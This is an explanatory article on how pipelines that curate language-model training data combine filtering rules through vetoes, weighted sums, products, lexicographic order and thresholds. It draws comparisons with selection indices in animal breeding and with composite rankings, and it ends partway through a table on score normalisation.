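# Combining data curation rules: weighted sums, hard vetoes and thresholds

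## What are curation rules, and how are they combined?

A large language model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. It gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, a long first stage that adjusts its parameters to better predict trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Instruction tuning comes later and uses far less data. It trains the model on requests paired with good responses, so that the model learns to answer a question instead of continuing it. Data curation is the work of deciding what goes into the training data at both stages.

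Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of websites since 2007. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, put it at around 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added every month. A lot of this text consists of menus, error messages, lists of keywords and copies of other pages. In the Pile, a well-known corpus, the most common runs of 13 tokens are repeated characters, including a string of dashes that occurs 11 million times.

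Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, give the usual reasons for filtering. Boilerplate and gibberish can make a model worse, possibly because people rarely use models to produce them, and heavy duplication also does harm. But filtering too hard leaves too little text to train on. In practice, developers discard most of what they crawl. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran standard filters over a random sample of Common Crawl. An English-language filter alone left 28.2% of the tokens, and the full pipeline behind DCLM-Baseline, a widely used corpus, left 2.1%. Whether developers should discard this much is disputed, since in the same experiments large models with enough training did best on the unfiltered text.

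Nobody can read billions of pages, so developers write curation rules, which are tests or scores that a computer applies to each document to help decide whether it enters the training data. Albalak and colleagues split any rule into a utility function, which gives each document a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses that number to decide whether to keep the document. For example, a utility function might count the tokens on a page, and the selection mechanism might keep only pages with more than ten. Ten is then the threshold, the score a page must exceed to be kept. A hard veto is a rule that discards any document that fails it, whatever the document's other scores.

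The documents that remain after all the rules are applied form the kept set, and the retention rate is the share kept. This rate needs a unit, such as documents or tokens, because a rule that discards mostly short pages can remove half the documents but only a tenth of the tokens.

### Kinds of rule

Language identification usually comes early in the pipeline. A small classifier uses short runs of letters to estimate the probability that a page is in the desired language, such as English, and the pipeline drops pages that score below a threshold. The threshold varies widely between corpora. C4, a corpus from 2020, used 0.99, FineWeb used 0.65, and *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) used 0.5, which still removed 61.7% of its data by size. C4 used a different classifier from the other two, so its threshold is not strictly comparable.

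Blocklists reject pages by their web address or the words they contain. FineWeb's pipeline dropped pages whose address was on a list of adult sites. C4 dropped any page containing even one word from a list of obscenities, and later developers criticised this for removing legal and medical pages.

Heuristic filters are hand-written rules on surface features such as length, repetition or punctuation. Most later pipelines borrow from the rules used for MassiveText, the training corpus of the 2021 language model Gopher. Among other things, these rules require a document to have between 50 and 100,000 words and an average word length of 3 to 10 characters. FineWeb adds a rule that discards a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such rules take little compute and that anyone can see what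 they do. But they capture only the surface of a document, and developers have to retune the thresholds for each corpus or language.

Deduplication differs from all of these because it compares documents with one another, so whether it removes a page depends on the other pages in the dataset. FineWeb's version breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences, computes a compact fingerprint from them, groups pages that are at least about 75% similar, and keeps one page from each group at random.

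A quality classifier is a small model trained to predict whether a document counts as high quality. Its scores depend on which examples represent "high quality" in training. The classifier used for the corpus in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) was trained on instruction-style data and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, with random web pages as the contrasting examples. A reference-similarity filter instead scores a document by its likeness to a chosen sample of good text. The best-known one measures how well a simple language model trained on Wikipedia predicts the page. Soldaini and colleagues object to the term "quality filter" because, they argue, readers will take it to mean informative or well written, when the criteria are "inherently ideological".

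The last kind of rule uses a judge model, a language model that developers prompt to score a document or a response. Running a large judge over an entire crawl costs too much, so Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5 and trained a small classifier to predict those grades. They then ran the classifier over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb to produce a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu. Instruction datasets are small enough that a judge can often grade every example directly.

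FineWeb-Edu made the single quality score popular, but Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) argue in *propella-1* that one number merges several qualities. For example, a closely reasoned legal analysis may get a poor educational score, and a page with a good score may be full of advertising. Their model instead gives each document 18 separate labels, so a curator can ask for deep reasoning, little commercial bias and no personal data at the same time. The curator must then choose how to combine the labels into a single decision.

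### Ways of combining them

Here, s₁(x), …, sₙ(x) are the scores of a document x under n rules, where higher is better, and t is a threshold. Five methods cover nearly all the ways developers combine these rules.

| Method | Formula |
|---|---|
| Pass-all (AND) | Keep x if s₁(x) ≥ t₁ and s₂(x) ≥ t₂ and … and sₙ(x) ≥ tₙ |
| Pass-any (OR) | Keep x if at least one sᵢ(x) ≥ tᵢ; on a common scale, if max(s₁(x), …, sₙ(x)) ≥ t |
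| Weighted sum | Rank x by w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + wₙsₙ(x) |
| Product | Rank x by s₁(x) × s₂(x) × … × sₙ(x) |
| Lexicographic order | Put x before y if s₁(x) > s₁(y), or if s₁(x) = s₁(y) and s₂(x) > s₂(y), and so on |

Pass-all treats every rule as a hard veto. When the rules run one after another, they form a pass-all cascade. *Edu-QuRating* (2026), for example, keeps only text that scores above the median on each of factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. Documentation often describes pass-all as a list of conditions, any one of which discards the page. This is equivalent to keeping a page only if it passes every test, though it is easy to mistake for pass-any.

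Real pass-any rules are rarer. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) ran three quality classifiers, split each one's ranking into 20 buckets numbered 0 to 19, and gave every document the highest of its three bucket numbers. A document therefore lands in the top bucket even if only one classifier ranks it in its top 5%.

In a weighted sum, a high score on one rule can offset a low score on another, at a rate the weights are supposed to set. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) gives equal weight to an educational score, the DCLM classifier's score and similarity to Wikipedia. It puts each on a scale of 0 to 5 and adds the three together, so the total falls between 0 and 15.

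A product also lets a high score make up for a low one, except that a zero anywhere makes the total zero. If every score is 0 or 1, the product is the same as pass-all. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) compares the sum and the product of the same two scores: how central a page is in the network of web links, and its rating from the DCLM classifier. It first rescales each score s to exp(s − m), where m is the highest score in the pool, so the best document gets 1 and the rest fall between 0 and 1. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product ranks documents in the same order as the sum of the original scores. The "additive" version sums the rescaled values, so it can rank them differently.

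Lexicographic order is the order of a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. It appears mostly in small decisions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents an open-weight model from the developer Reflection, describes a pipeline that uses it to choose between copies of the same code file found in several repositories. The pipeline selects the copy from the repository with more stars and forks (two signs of popularity among programmers), then uses fixed tie-breakers to settle any ties.

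### Where the cutoff goes

A ranking needs a cutoff to determine which documents are kept. A fixed threshold keeps documents that reach a set score, such as the pages scoring at least 3 out of 5 in FineWeb-Edu. A percentile threshold keeps a set share, as when *DataComp-LM* keeps the top 10% of documents by classifier score. A top-k cutoff keeps a set number of the highest-ranked documents, which suits a project with a fixed training budget.

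Fixed thresholds, percentile cutoffs and top k behave differently when the pool changes. If next month's crawl contains more rubbish than this month's, a fixed threshold keeps a smaller share of it. A percentile cutoff keeps the same share, which now includes worse pages, and top k keeps the same number of pages regardless of quality. The result of a percentile cutoff also depends on what earlier rules removed, because the top 10% of a cleaned pool contains different documents from the top 10% of a raw one.

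Albalak and colleagues note that, instead of using a sharp cutoff, a pipeline can keep documents at random with a probability that rises with the score, which deliberately lets some low-scoring text through. Quality classifiers often work this way, but heuristic filters almost never do.

### One page through a pipeline

This example follows an imaginary page through the pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The page is a forum thread of about 600 words in which a plumber and two homeowners work out why a boiler keeps losing pressure.

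The thread first goes through a series of hard vetoes. Its web address must not be on a blocklist of spam and adult sites. It must be neither too short nor too long, contain enough letters and not too many symbols, and avoid heavy repetition and stock spam phrases. A classifier must then recognise it as English, and its individual sentences must pass a final set of checks. Good advice about boilers can't make up for failing any of these. If the forum software prints the same signature under every message, the thread may be removed for repetition before any rule rates its content. These vetoes reduced the pool from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

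The pipeline then removes duplicates in three steps. It removes exact copies, then near-copies, keeping the most recently crawled page of each group. Finally, it cuts long strings of text that recur across the collection, such as page headers and footers. If another site has copied the thread, the crawl date may determine which version survives. Deduplication left 9.7 billion documents.

The pipeline estimates the thread's quality only at this stage. One classifier assigns it to one of 24 topics and another gives it a quality score. The developers then rank the documents within each topic and divide each ranking into 20 tiers, so the thread is compared only with pages on the same topic. This pipeline has a single quality classifier, but one with several would combine their scores here by taking the maximum, sum or product. The tier determines how often the thread appears in training. The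 developers' example curve drops the bottom 40% of documents and includes the top 5% seven times.

Pipelines commonly apply vetoes that need little compute first and a ranked score last. *FLUX* (2026) describes most web pipelines as relying on the same generic rules for repetition, language and coarse quality. Saving compute is a good reason for this order, since each veto leaves less data for the slower scorers to process. The pattern appears in fine-tuning as well. To train a model to summarise scientific papers, *Less is More* (2026) uses one metric that needs little compute to select 10,000 examples out of 100,000, then combines several metrics to select the best 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000.

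Newer pipelines combine rules in more complicated ways. Su and colleagues apply heuristic filters only to text that their classifiers scored low. Beam's developers first sort web pages by subject, then apply different rules to each subject. They test for mathematics, then code, then other science and engineering, and assign each page to the first subject whose threshold it passes. For code, some heuristics discard a page only if its quality score is also low, which puts a pass-any rule (satisfy the heuristic or score well) inside a larger pass-all rule. They use no quality classifier for mathematics. For general English text, they apply heuristic vetoes, then a classifier threshold, then rank what remains into 20 tiers and keep the top nine.

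### The choice nobody made

Few developers design such a sequence from scratch. RefinedWeb, a 2023 corpus, modelled its heuristics on MassiveText's. DCLM adopted RefinedWeb's heuristics, and Olmo 3 uses DCLM's with minor changes. FineWeb's base filters kept MassiveText's thresholds unchanged. Each borrowing is reasonable, and careful teams train test models to see whether an added step raises benchmark scores. But a better average score does not show which documents the whole sequence has removed, or whether anyone would have agreed to remove them if asked directly.

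Rules that suit one kind of text can be badly wrong for another. Albalak and colleagues give the example of a code filter that keeps only files with 15% to 65% alphabetic characters, which would discard many books if applied to ordinary prose. Beam's developers measured the reverse problem by running the customary MassiveText-style filters, at the usual thresholds, over the technical web pages they had chosen for training. The filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each of the three technical collections (mathematics, code, and other science and engineering), about 1.8 trillion tokens in all, even though no rule in the set refers to mathematics or programming. Reflection kept the pages because its pipeline separated them out before the general filtering step.

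## How do sums, vetoes and rankings choose different data from the same scores?

Suppose a developer has scored six documents from 1 to 10 for accuracy and for clarity, and has room for only two of them.

| Document | Accuracy | Clarity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| School newspaper | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Bland summary | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Repair forum thread | 9 | 3 | 12 |
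| Advertisement | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Lab notes | 10 | 1 | 11 |

Adding the scores with equal weights selects the encyclopedia entry and the school newspaper. A pass-all rule with a threshold of 6 on both scores selects the encyclopedia entry and the bland summary, because the newspaper falls one point short on accuracy. Lexicographic order with accuracy first selects the lab notes and the forum thread, and the encyclopedia entry comes third despite having the highest total. Lexicographic order with clarity first selects the advertisement and the newspaper. Each of the six documents is selected by at least one of these methods.

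### The shape of each method

The differences are easiest to see on a chart with accuracy along the bottom and clarity up the side. Each document is a point, and each method keeps all the documents in one region of the chart, called its acceptance region.

A weighted sum keeps everything above a sloping straight line, which is a diagonal when the weights are equal. Raising the threshold moves the line towards the top right, and changing the weights tilts it. Two vetoes keep a rectangle in the top right of the chart, with its lower left corner at the two thresholds, here (6, 6). Lexicographic order with accuracy first keeps a vertical strip along the right-hand edge. The strip runs the full height of the chart, so it includes the lab notes, which have a clarity of 1.

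With the sloping line, a high score can compensate for a low one. With equal weights, one point of accuracy is worth one point of clarity. The summary, the forum thread and the advertisement all total 12, so they rank equally, though few people would consider them equally good. If accuracy counts double, the forum thread and the lab notes tie for second place and the newspaper drops to fourth. If accuracy counts more than five times as much as clarity, the sum selects the lab notes and the forum thread, the same pair that lexicographic order selects.

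Under vetoes, a high score on one rule can't make up for a low score on another. Vetoes also give no credit for exceeding a threshold, so a document that scores 6 and 6 does as well as one that scores 8 and 8. That is why vetoes keep the summary, even though the encyclopedia entry beats it on both scores and no weighted sum with positive weights would put the summary in the top two.

Lexicographic order doesn't allow compensation either, and the second rule often has little or no effect because a finely graded first score leaves very few ties to break. A developer might keep the top 100,000 documents from a pool of a million. If the first score is a whole number from 0 to 5, the cutoff will probably fall among many thousands of documents with the same score, and the second rule will determine which of them get in. If the first score is a probability with six decimal places, spread evenly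 between 0 and 1, there is about one document for each possible value. The second rule then affects the selection of only one or two documents, so a developer who wrote "accuracy first, then clarity" is in practice filtering for accuracy alone.

Rounding the first score restores the second rule's influence, but the result depends on how coarsely the developer rounds. If accuracy scores of 8, 9 and 10 count as a tie, the ranking selects the encyclopedia entry and the forum thread. If all scores from 6 to 10 count as a tie, it selects the encyclopedia entry and the summary, as the vetoes did.

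### The comparison from animal breeding

Animal breeders have the same problem. A farmer wants sheep with heavier fleeces and better wool, can keep only some of the lambs for breeding, and has to decide how to use several measurements at once. In 1942 the geneticists L. N. Hazel and J. L. Lush compared three ways of doing it:

- **Tandem selection** improves one trait for some generations, then moves to the next. Within a single generation it selects on one trait only, much like lexicographic order on a finely graded score.
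- **Independent culling levels** set a minimum for each trait and reject any animal that misses one. This is a pass-all rule.
- **A total score, or selection index,** adds up the traits with weights. This is a weighted sum.

Hazel and Lush assumed that the traits were independent and had equal economic value, variance and heritability (the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences). Under those conditions, selecting on the total score produced the most genetic improvement and tandem selection the least. Young (1961), in *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection*, extended the comparison to traits that differ in importance and to pairs of correlated traits.

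Young's formulas use two quantities, λ and I. λ is the importance of a trait, calculated as its economic weight times its heritability times its standard deviation. For a document score, the nearest equivalent of heritability would be how reliably the score tracks the quality it is meant to measure. I is how far the average of the selected animals is above the population average, in standard deviations, on whatever measure the breeder selects by. If that measure follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the breeder keeps the top share p of the animals, then I = z/p, where z is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff. For the top 10%, I is about 1.755.

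For n independent traits, the expected gains are:

| Method | Expected gain in total value |
|---|---|
| One trait only | I × λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest λ |
| Culling levels | i₁λ₁ + i₂λ₂ + … + iₙλₙ |
| Index | I × √(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²) |

In the culling formula, each iⱼ is calculated the same way as I, but from the share of animals that passes that one test. These shares must multiply to p.

Suppose two independent traits have λ = 1 and a breeder keeps 10% of the animals. Selecting on one trait gains 1.755 units. With two equal culling levels, each test must pass √0.1, or 31.6%, of the animals, which gives an i of 1.125 and a total gain of 2.25. With an index, the sum of the two traits has a standard deviation of √2, so the gain is 1.755 × √2, or 2.48. This is 10% more than with culling levels and 41% more than with selection on one trait.

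The cutoffs explain the gap between the index and the culling levels. Each culling level is 0.48 standard deviations above average. An animal that scores 0.5 on both traits passes, with a total of 1.0. An animal that scores 3.0 on one and 0.4 on the other fails, with a total of 3.4. The index keeps every animal with a total above 1.81, so it rejects the first animal and keeps the second.

The index's advantage over culling grows with the number of traits. For n equally important traits, the gain from the index divided by the gain from culling is I/(i√n), where I is the selection intensity on the index and i is the intensity on each trait under culling. When the breeder keeps 10% of the animals, the index gains about 25% more than culling with four traits and 46% more with eight. The advantage shrinks as selection gets stricter. For two equally important traits, Young put it at 19% when the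 breeder keeps 80% of the animals and 9% when the breeder keeps 5%.

The weighted sum's lead over separate minimums also shrinks when one trait matters more than the other. If the breeder keeps 10% of animals, the lead falls to 7% when one trait is twice as important and to 2% when it is five times as important. At two to one, the breeder should set minimums that 14% of animals pass on the more important trait and 71% pass on the other. At four to one, the breeder should set no minimum for the lesser trait. Young concluded that the choice of method matters only when the traits are roughly equal in importance.

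Correlation between the measurements can matter more. For two equally important traits, with 10% of the animals kept, the index leads by 3% if the correlation is 0.5 and by 22% if it is −0.5. When animals that score high on one trait tend to score low on the other, few clear both minimums, so the breeder has to set them low to find enough animals. With half the animals kept, the lead at −0.5 rises to 43%.

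The index was at least as efficient as culling levels in every case Young examined. This is expected because the breeder wants the highest total and the index ranks animals by the best estimate of that total, so no other way of picking the same number of animals should do better on average. The analysis is useful mainly for showing the size of the gap, which is often small.

Culling does badly when the breeder sets the culling levels carelessly. In *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling*, Batista, Gaynor and colleagues (2021) simulated 20 cycles of plant breeding for two traits with a genetic correlation of −0.5, choosing 50 parents from 5,000 plants in each cycle. Culling did nearly as well as the index when the simulation recalculated the best culling levels every cycle. When it instead kept 10% on each trait, the index was 10% more efficient at turning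 genetic diversity into improvement if the traits were equally important. The index was 128% more efficient if the second trait was 2.5 times as important as the first, and 310% if it was five times as important.

The best thresholds in the simulation were far from equal. When the two traits were equally important, the best first test kept 29% of plants and the second kept about 3.4% of those. When the second trait was five times as important, the best first test kept 99%. Breeders sometimes prefer culling levels because they don't want to assign an economic value to each trait, but Batista and colleagues point out that finding the best levels requires the same economic weights as an index. A data pipeline has the same problem, because thresholds of 6 on accuracy and 6 on clarity imply something about how much each is worth, even if nobody has considered it.

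### How far the result applies to documents

Young's result depends on the aim being a linear sum, in which each extra point on a trait is worth the same amount regardless of the other traits. Finney (1962), in *Genetic gains under three methods of selection*, extended the formulas to any number of correlated traits and warned that a breeder may have a different aim, such as getting as much as possible of one trait while keeping only a small chance that the others fall below certain limits. Culling levels may then compare more favourably with the index.

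Nobody has shown that a training document's value is a linear sum of its quality scores, and in some cases it clearly isn't. If a faulty conversion has turned a page into random characters, the accuracy of the original text adds nothing, so the page's value is closer to a product of its scores than to a sum.

The result also assumes that the weights are right. Small errors may not matter much, since Philipsson, Banos and Arnason (1994), in *Present and Future Uses of Selection Index Methodology in Dairy Cattle*, describe index results as fairly robust to moderate changes in the economic weights. Leaving out a trait is worse. In their simulation of cattle breeding, an index that ignored traits such as fertility and resistance to udder infections was 15% to 25% less efficient when those traits were part of the goal. Similarly, an index of accuracy and clarity would not account for whether a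 document was selling something.

Experiments on language models suggest that poor weights can lower accuracy more than the choice between sums and vetoes. In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, selected from the same corpus in different ways. They scored documents for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness, then compared several ways of using the four scores. The table gives average accuracy on the study's main benchmarks.

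| Selection method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 43.78 |
| Equal-weight mean of the four scores | 44.13 |
| Pass-all on the four scores | 45.17 |
| Readability alone | 45.89 |
| Weighted sum with learned weights | 46.35 |

To learn the weights, Zhuang and colleagues trained hundreds of very small models, each on data selected with a different random set of weights. They fitted a second model to predict how well each set of weights would do, then used it to search for a better set. The resulting sum beat the pass-all rule, as Young's analysis would suggest, but the equal-weight mean lost to it. Both the mean and the pass-all rule did worse than readability alone. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the mean's weak result partly to the scores having very different distributions, so that equal weights don't give them equal influence. The differences are only a point or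 two, so the exact order may not hold elsewhere.

*FIRE* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with four other quality scores. A model trained on data selected by the plain average of these scores reached 47.1% on eight benchmarks, slightly below random selection at 47.5% and selection by the best single score at 48.1%. The researchers then put the scores on a common scale and gave more weight to those that were reliable and did not duplicate the others, and this weighted sum reached 50.0%. In both studies, a sum worked well only after the researchers had put effort into its weights.

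Pipelines also break the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. Quality classifiers often give most pages scores near 0 or near 1, and earlier filters have already cut off part of the distribution. Finney pointed out that each round of selection in breeding distorts the bell curve, and that formulas that ignore this usually overestimate the gains from the next round. Young's percentages are therefore a rough guide to when the method matters, and they don't predict how much a language model will improve.

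Noise in the scores also makes the methods choose more similar data. In the simulation by Batista and colleagues, the index and culling selected much more similar plants when the trait estimates were inaccurate. With accurate estimates, the index chose more plants that were excellent on one trait and ordinary on the other. After 20 cycles with near-perfect estimates, culling had reduced genetic variation (measured by its standard deviation) by 68% and 55% for the two traits, while the index had reduced it by only 3% and 4%. These figures don't transfer to a corpus, because documents aren't bred over generations, but the direction of the difference probably does. A sum admits specialists of opposite kinds, such as a newspaper and a repair thread, while vetoes admit documents that are more alike.

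### When a veto is the right choice

A veto is right when one defect makes a document worthless or unlawful to use, however well it scores otherwise. Examples include a document the developer has no legal right to use, a page that exposes someone's medical records, and a page that contains only an error message. A weighted sum can imitate a veto only if the penalty is so large that no combination of other scores can cancel it. In that case a veto is the better choice because it has the same effect and is easier to read and check.

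Langston University's *How to Select for Several Traits at the Same Time*, a guide for goat farmers, recommends culling levels where there is a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable animals. It quotes a breeder who accepts losing some good animals in order to catch all the bad ones. That trade makes sense if a bad animal does a lot of harm and good ones are easy to replace, but it works poorly for rare material. A developer who vetoes every page with a clarity score below 6 loses the repair thread, and may have no other account of that fault.

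Vetoes also save money. A breeder can cull an animal early, before paying to raise it and measure its adult traits, and a data pipeline can likewise reject a document before paying to compute its remaining scores. A pass-all cascade may therefore be the better choice overall even where a weighted sum would select slightly better documents. The saving is smaller if the developer is going to compute all the scores anyway.

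A veto is hardest to justify when other qualities could make up for the defect, as they can for poor clarity. A badly written page with rare and accurate information can be worth more than a polished page with neither. A sharp threshold also treats nearly identical documents very differently. The newspaper would have passed both tests with one more point of accuracy, and an automatic score can easily be off by that much. A one-point error moves a sum by only one point, but it can change whether a document passes a veto. Each further veto adds another chance of losing a good document by mistake.

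One practical approach is to make a rule a veto when no score on the other rules would justify keeping a document that fails it. Otherwise, the rule belongs in the sum, or the veto needs an exception. For example, the code heuristics in Beam's pipeline discard a page only when its quality score is also low.

The two methods can also be combined. A developer can set low minimums to remove unusable documents, then rank the rest. In the example, a minimum of 3 on both scores removes the lab notes and the advertisement. Ranking the remaining four by accuracy selects the forum thread and the encyclopedia entry, a pair that neither the equal-weight sum nor the thresholds of 6 would have chosen. This is close to the aim Finney described, since it maximizes one quality while keeping the others above a minimum.

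### Balanced documents that no weighting can select

Some reasonable documents can't come first in a weighted sum, whatever the weights. If the encyclopedia entry is removed from the example and the developer can keep only one document, the summary, with scores of 6 and 6, becomes a sensible candidate, because any document that beats it on one score does worse on the other.

Let w be the weight on accuracy and 1 − w the weight on clarity. The newspaper's total is 5w + 9(1 − w), which simplifies to 9 − 4w. The forum thread's total is 3 + 6w, and the summary's is always 6. The summary beats the newspaper only if w is above 0.75, and beats the forum thread only if w is below 0.5. No value of w satisfies both conditions, so the summary can never come first.

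A document is on the Pareto frontier if every document that beats it on one score loses to it on another. These documents form the outer edge of the chart. Picking the document with the highest weighted sum is like sliding a straight line in from the top right until it touches a document, with the weights setting the line's slope. If the frontier bulges outwards, every document on it can be touched first at some slope. If the frontier has a dent, the line touches the documents on either side and misses the ones inside. At the summary's accuracy of 6, a straight line from the newspaper to the forum thread has a clarity of 7.5. The summary's clarity is only 6, so it is in the dent.

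Mathematicians call a frontier with such a dent non-convex. *A Framework for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Completed Scalarization Functions* (2023) credits this limit on weighted sums to Das and Dennis in 1997, among others. If the whole frontier curves inwards, a weighted sum can reach only its two ends, as *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains. Trying more weights doesn't help, according to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a study of engineering design that also describes one way a dent can form. Several families of designs may each have a frontier that bulges outwards, yet the overall frontier can have dents where one family gives way to another. A web crawl could easily produce the same shape, since it mixes encyclopedias, forums and advertising, each with its own trade-off between accuracy and clarity.

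Other methods can pick documents in the dent. One is to set a minimum on one score and rank by the other. With a minimum of 6 for accuracy, the summary has the highest clarity of the remaining documents. A minimum set too high, however, leaves nothing to choose from. Another is the weighted Tchebycheff method, which *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning and Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2021) lists as an alternative to the weighted sum. In its simplest form, it measures how far each document falls short of an ideal on each score, and picks the document whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the ideal is 10 on both scores, the largest shortfall is 4 for the summary, 5 for the newspaper and 7 for the forum thread, so the method picks the summary.

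A corpus can have balanced average scores even if no single document is balanced. The newspaper and the forum thread together average 7 for accuracy and 6 for clarity, which is better than two documents like the summary. Whether a developer should still want the summary depends on how the model learns. If it can learn facts from one page and clear writing from another, the weighted sum loses nothing by skipping the summary. If it learns to explain things well only from pages that are both accurate and clear, skipping the summary causes a loss that the average doesn't show, and a minimum on each score makes more sense.

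## Do the weights in a weighted sum mean what they say?

In the last section, equal weights made accuracy and clarity count about equally because both scores ran from 1 to 10 and varied by similar amounts across documents. Scores in a real pipeline rarely have such similar ranges and spreads. One may be a probability that is close to 0 for most pages, another a rating from 0 to 5, and another a word count. A score's weight in the formula can then be very different from its effective weight, which is its influence on the final ranking.

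### Each score's share of the variance

A score affects a ranking only if it differs between documents. If every document scores 4 for cleanliness, adding that score raises every total by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. Variance measures how much a score differs between documents, so calculations of effective weights usually start with it.

Take a total T = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂. If a document's two scores are d₁ and d₂ above average, its total is w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ above average. Squaring this and averaging over all documents gives the variance of the total:

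Var(T) = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the scores and ρ is the correlation between them. If the scores are independent, ρ is 0 and the last term disappears, so each score contributes its squared weight times its variance.

Suppose two independent scores each have a weight of 0.5, and their standard deviations are 1 and 0.2. The first contributes 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 to the variance of the sum, and the second contributes 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. The first score therefore supplies 96% of the variance, even though the weights are equal. To give the scores equal influence, the developer would have to set the weights to 1/6 and 5/6.

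The second score affects which documents are kept a little more than you would expect from those percentages. If both scores follow a bell curve and the pipeline keeps the top 10% of documents, deleting the second score from the formula would replace about 14% of the kept documents, compared with about 53% if the two scores had equal influence.

When scores are correlated, the last term in the formula belongs to both of them, and the usual convention gives half to each. A score's effective weight is then the covariance between its weighted value and the total, divided by the variance of the total:

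eᵢ = Cov(wᵢsᵢ, T) / Var(T)

These shares always add up to 1, but some can be negative. If two scores have equal spread, a correlation of −0.5, and written weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the second score's effective weight is −8%. Documents that score well on it tend to rank lower, even though its written weight is positive.

### Counting the same property several times

Correlation can also inflate a score's influence. Suppose a developer adds four scores with equal weights and equal spread, but three are copies of one another and the fourth is independent. The total is proportional to 3c + d, where c is the copied score and d is the independent one. The variance of 3c is nine times that of d, so the copied property supplies 90% of the total's variance. The weights on the three copies add up to only 75%, and a developer who counted them as one of two properties might have expected 50%.

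The copies don't have to be exact. If the three scores have correlations of 0.5 with one another, together they still supply 86% of the sum's variance. Three quality classifiers that favour the same style of writing could easily be this correlated. Putting every score on the same scale doesn't help, because rescaling leaves correlations unchanged. A developer can instead merge the overlapping scores into one, rescale the result, and then weight it against the rest.

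### The gap in published rankings

Statisticians have studied this problem in composite indicators, which rank countries or universities by adding up several measures. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration. The three scores have equal weights and equal variances. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are independent of both, publications have an effective weight of 23% and the other two have 39% each. A researcher could fairly complain that the formula undervalues research.

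Effective weights can be negative and assume straight-line relationships, so Paruolo and colleagues prefer to measure a component's importance by how much the variance of the ranking would fall, on average, if that component were held fixed. When the component and the total have a straight-line relationship, this equals their squared correlation. For correlated components the results add up to more than 100%, so the table below divides each by their sum.

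| Ranking | Component | Written weight | Share of measured importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | Employers' opinions | 10% | 24% |
| | Staff-to-student ratio | 20% | 9% |
| UN Human Development Index, 2009 | Life expectancy | 33% | 25% |
| | Enrolment in education | 11% | 25% |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 29% | 59% |
| | Sustainable world | 29% | 6% |

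In the Human Development Index, enrolment had a third of life expectancy's weight but about the same importance. The index's four components had correlations of 0.70 to 0.81, so they ranked countries in a similar order, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, some components are negatively correlated and partly cancel out, and two components with the same weight differ tenfold in importance.

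Changing the weights doesn't always fix this. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give each index's components their intended importance. In four of the five indices they tried, at least one of those weights was negative, so no set of positive weights could have produced the importance the publishers claimed. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a usable solution, which raised the "sustainable world" weight to 41% and cut the resources weight to 16%.

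The written weights precisely define the rate at which one score can make up for another. A developer who has thought about that rate may be content with a low effective weight. For example, if nearly all the pages in a pool are clean, cleanliness probably should have little effect on their order. It is a mistake to choose weights only by how important each score is, because the weighted sum uses them to trade one score against another.

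### Putting the scores on a common scale

Normalisation means rescaling scores before adding them. There are several common methods:

- Raw scores keep their original units, so the score with the widest spread usually dominates.
- Min-max scaling sets the lowest score in the pool to 0 and the highest to 1. The ranges then match, but the variances usually don't.
- A z-score subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives every score the same variance.
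- A rank replaces each score with its position in the pool, and a percentile is the rank divided by the number of documents. In a single pool, ranks and percentiles produce the same order.
- Exponential scaling, the exp(s − m) formula that *Hubs or Fringes* uses, stretches the differences among high scores and squeezes those among low ones.

The choice of scaling can change which document comes first. In this invented pool, each document has an educational rating from 0 to 5 and a classifier's probability that it is high quality. The last four columns show the equally weighted sum of the two scores after different kinds of scaling. For ranks, 5 is best.

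| Document | Rating | Probability | Raw | Z-score | Rank | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook chapter | 5 | 0.02 | 5.02 | 0.85 | 7 | 1.39 |
| Lecture notes | 4 | 0.10 | 4.10 | 0.36 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Museum guide | 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | −0.48 | 6 | 0.54 |
| Forum explanation | 2 | 0.95 | 2.95 | 1.29 | 7 | 1.05 |
| Product page | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | −2.01 | 2 | 0.41 |

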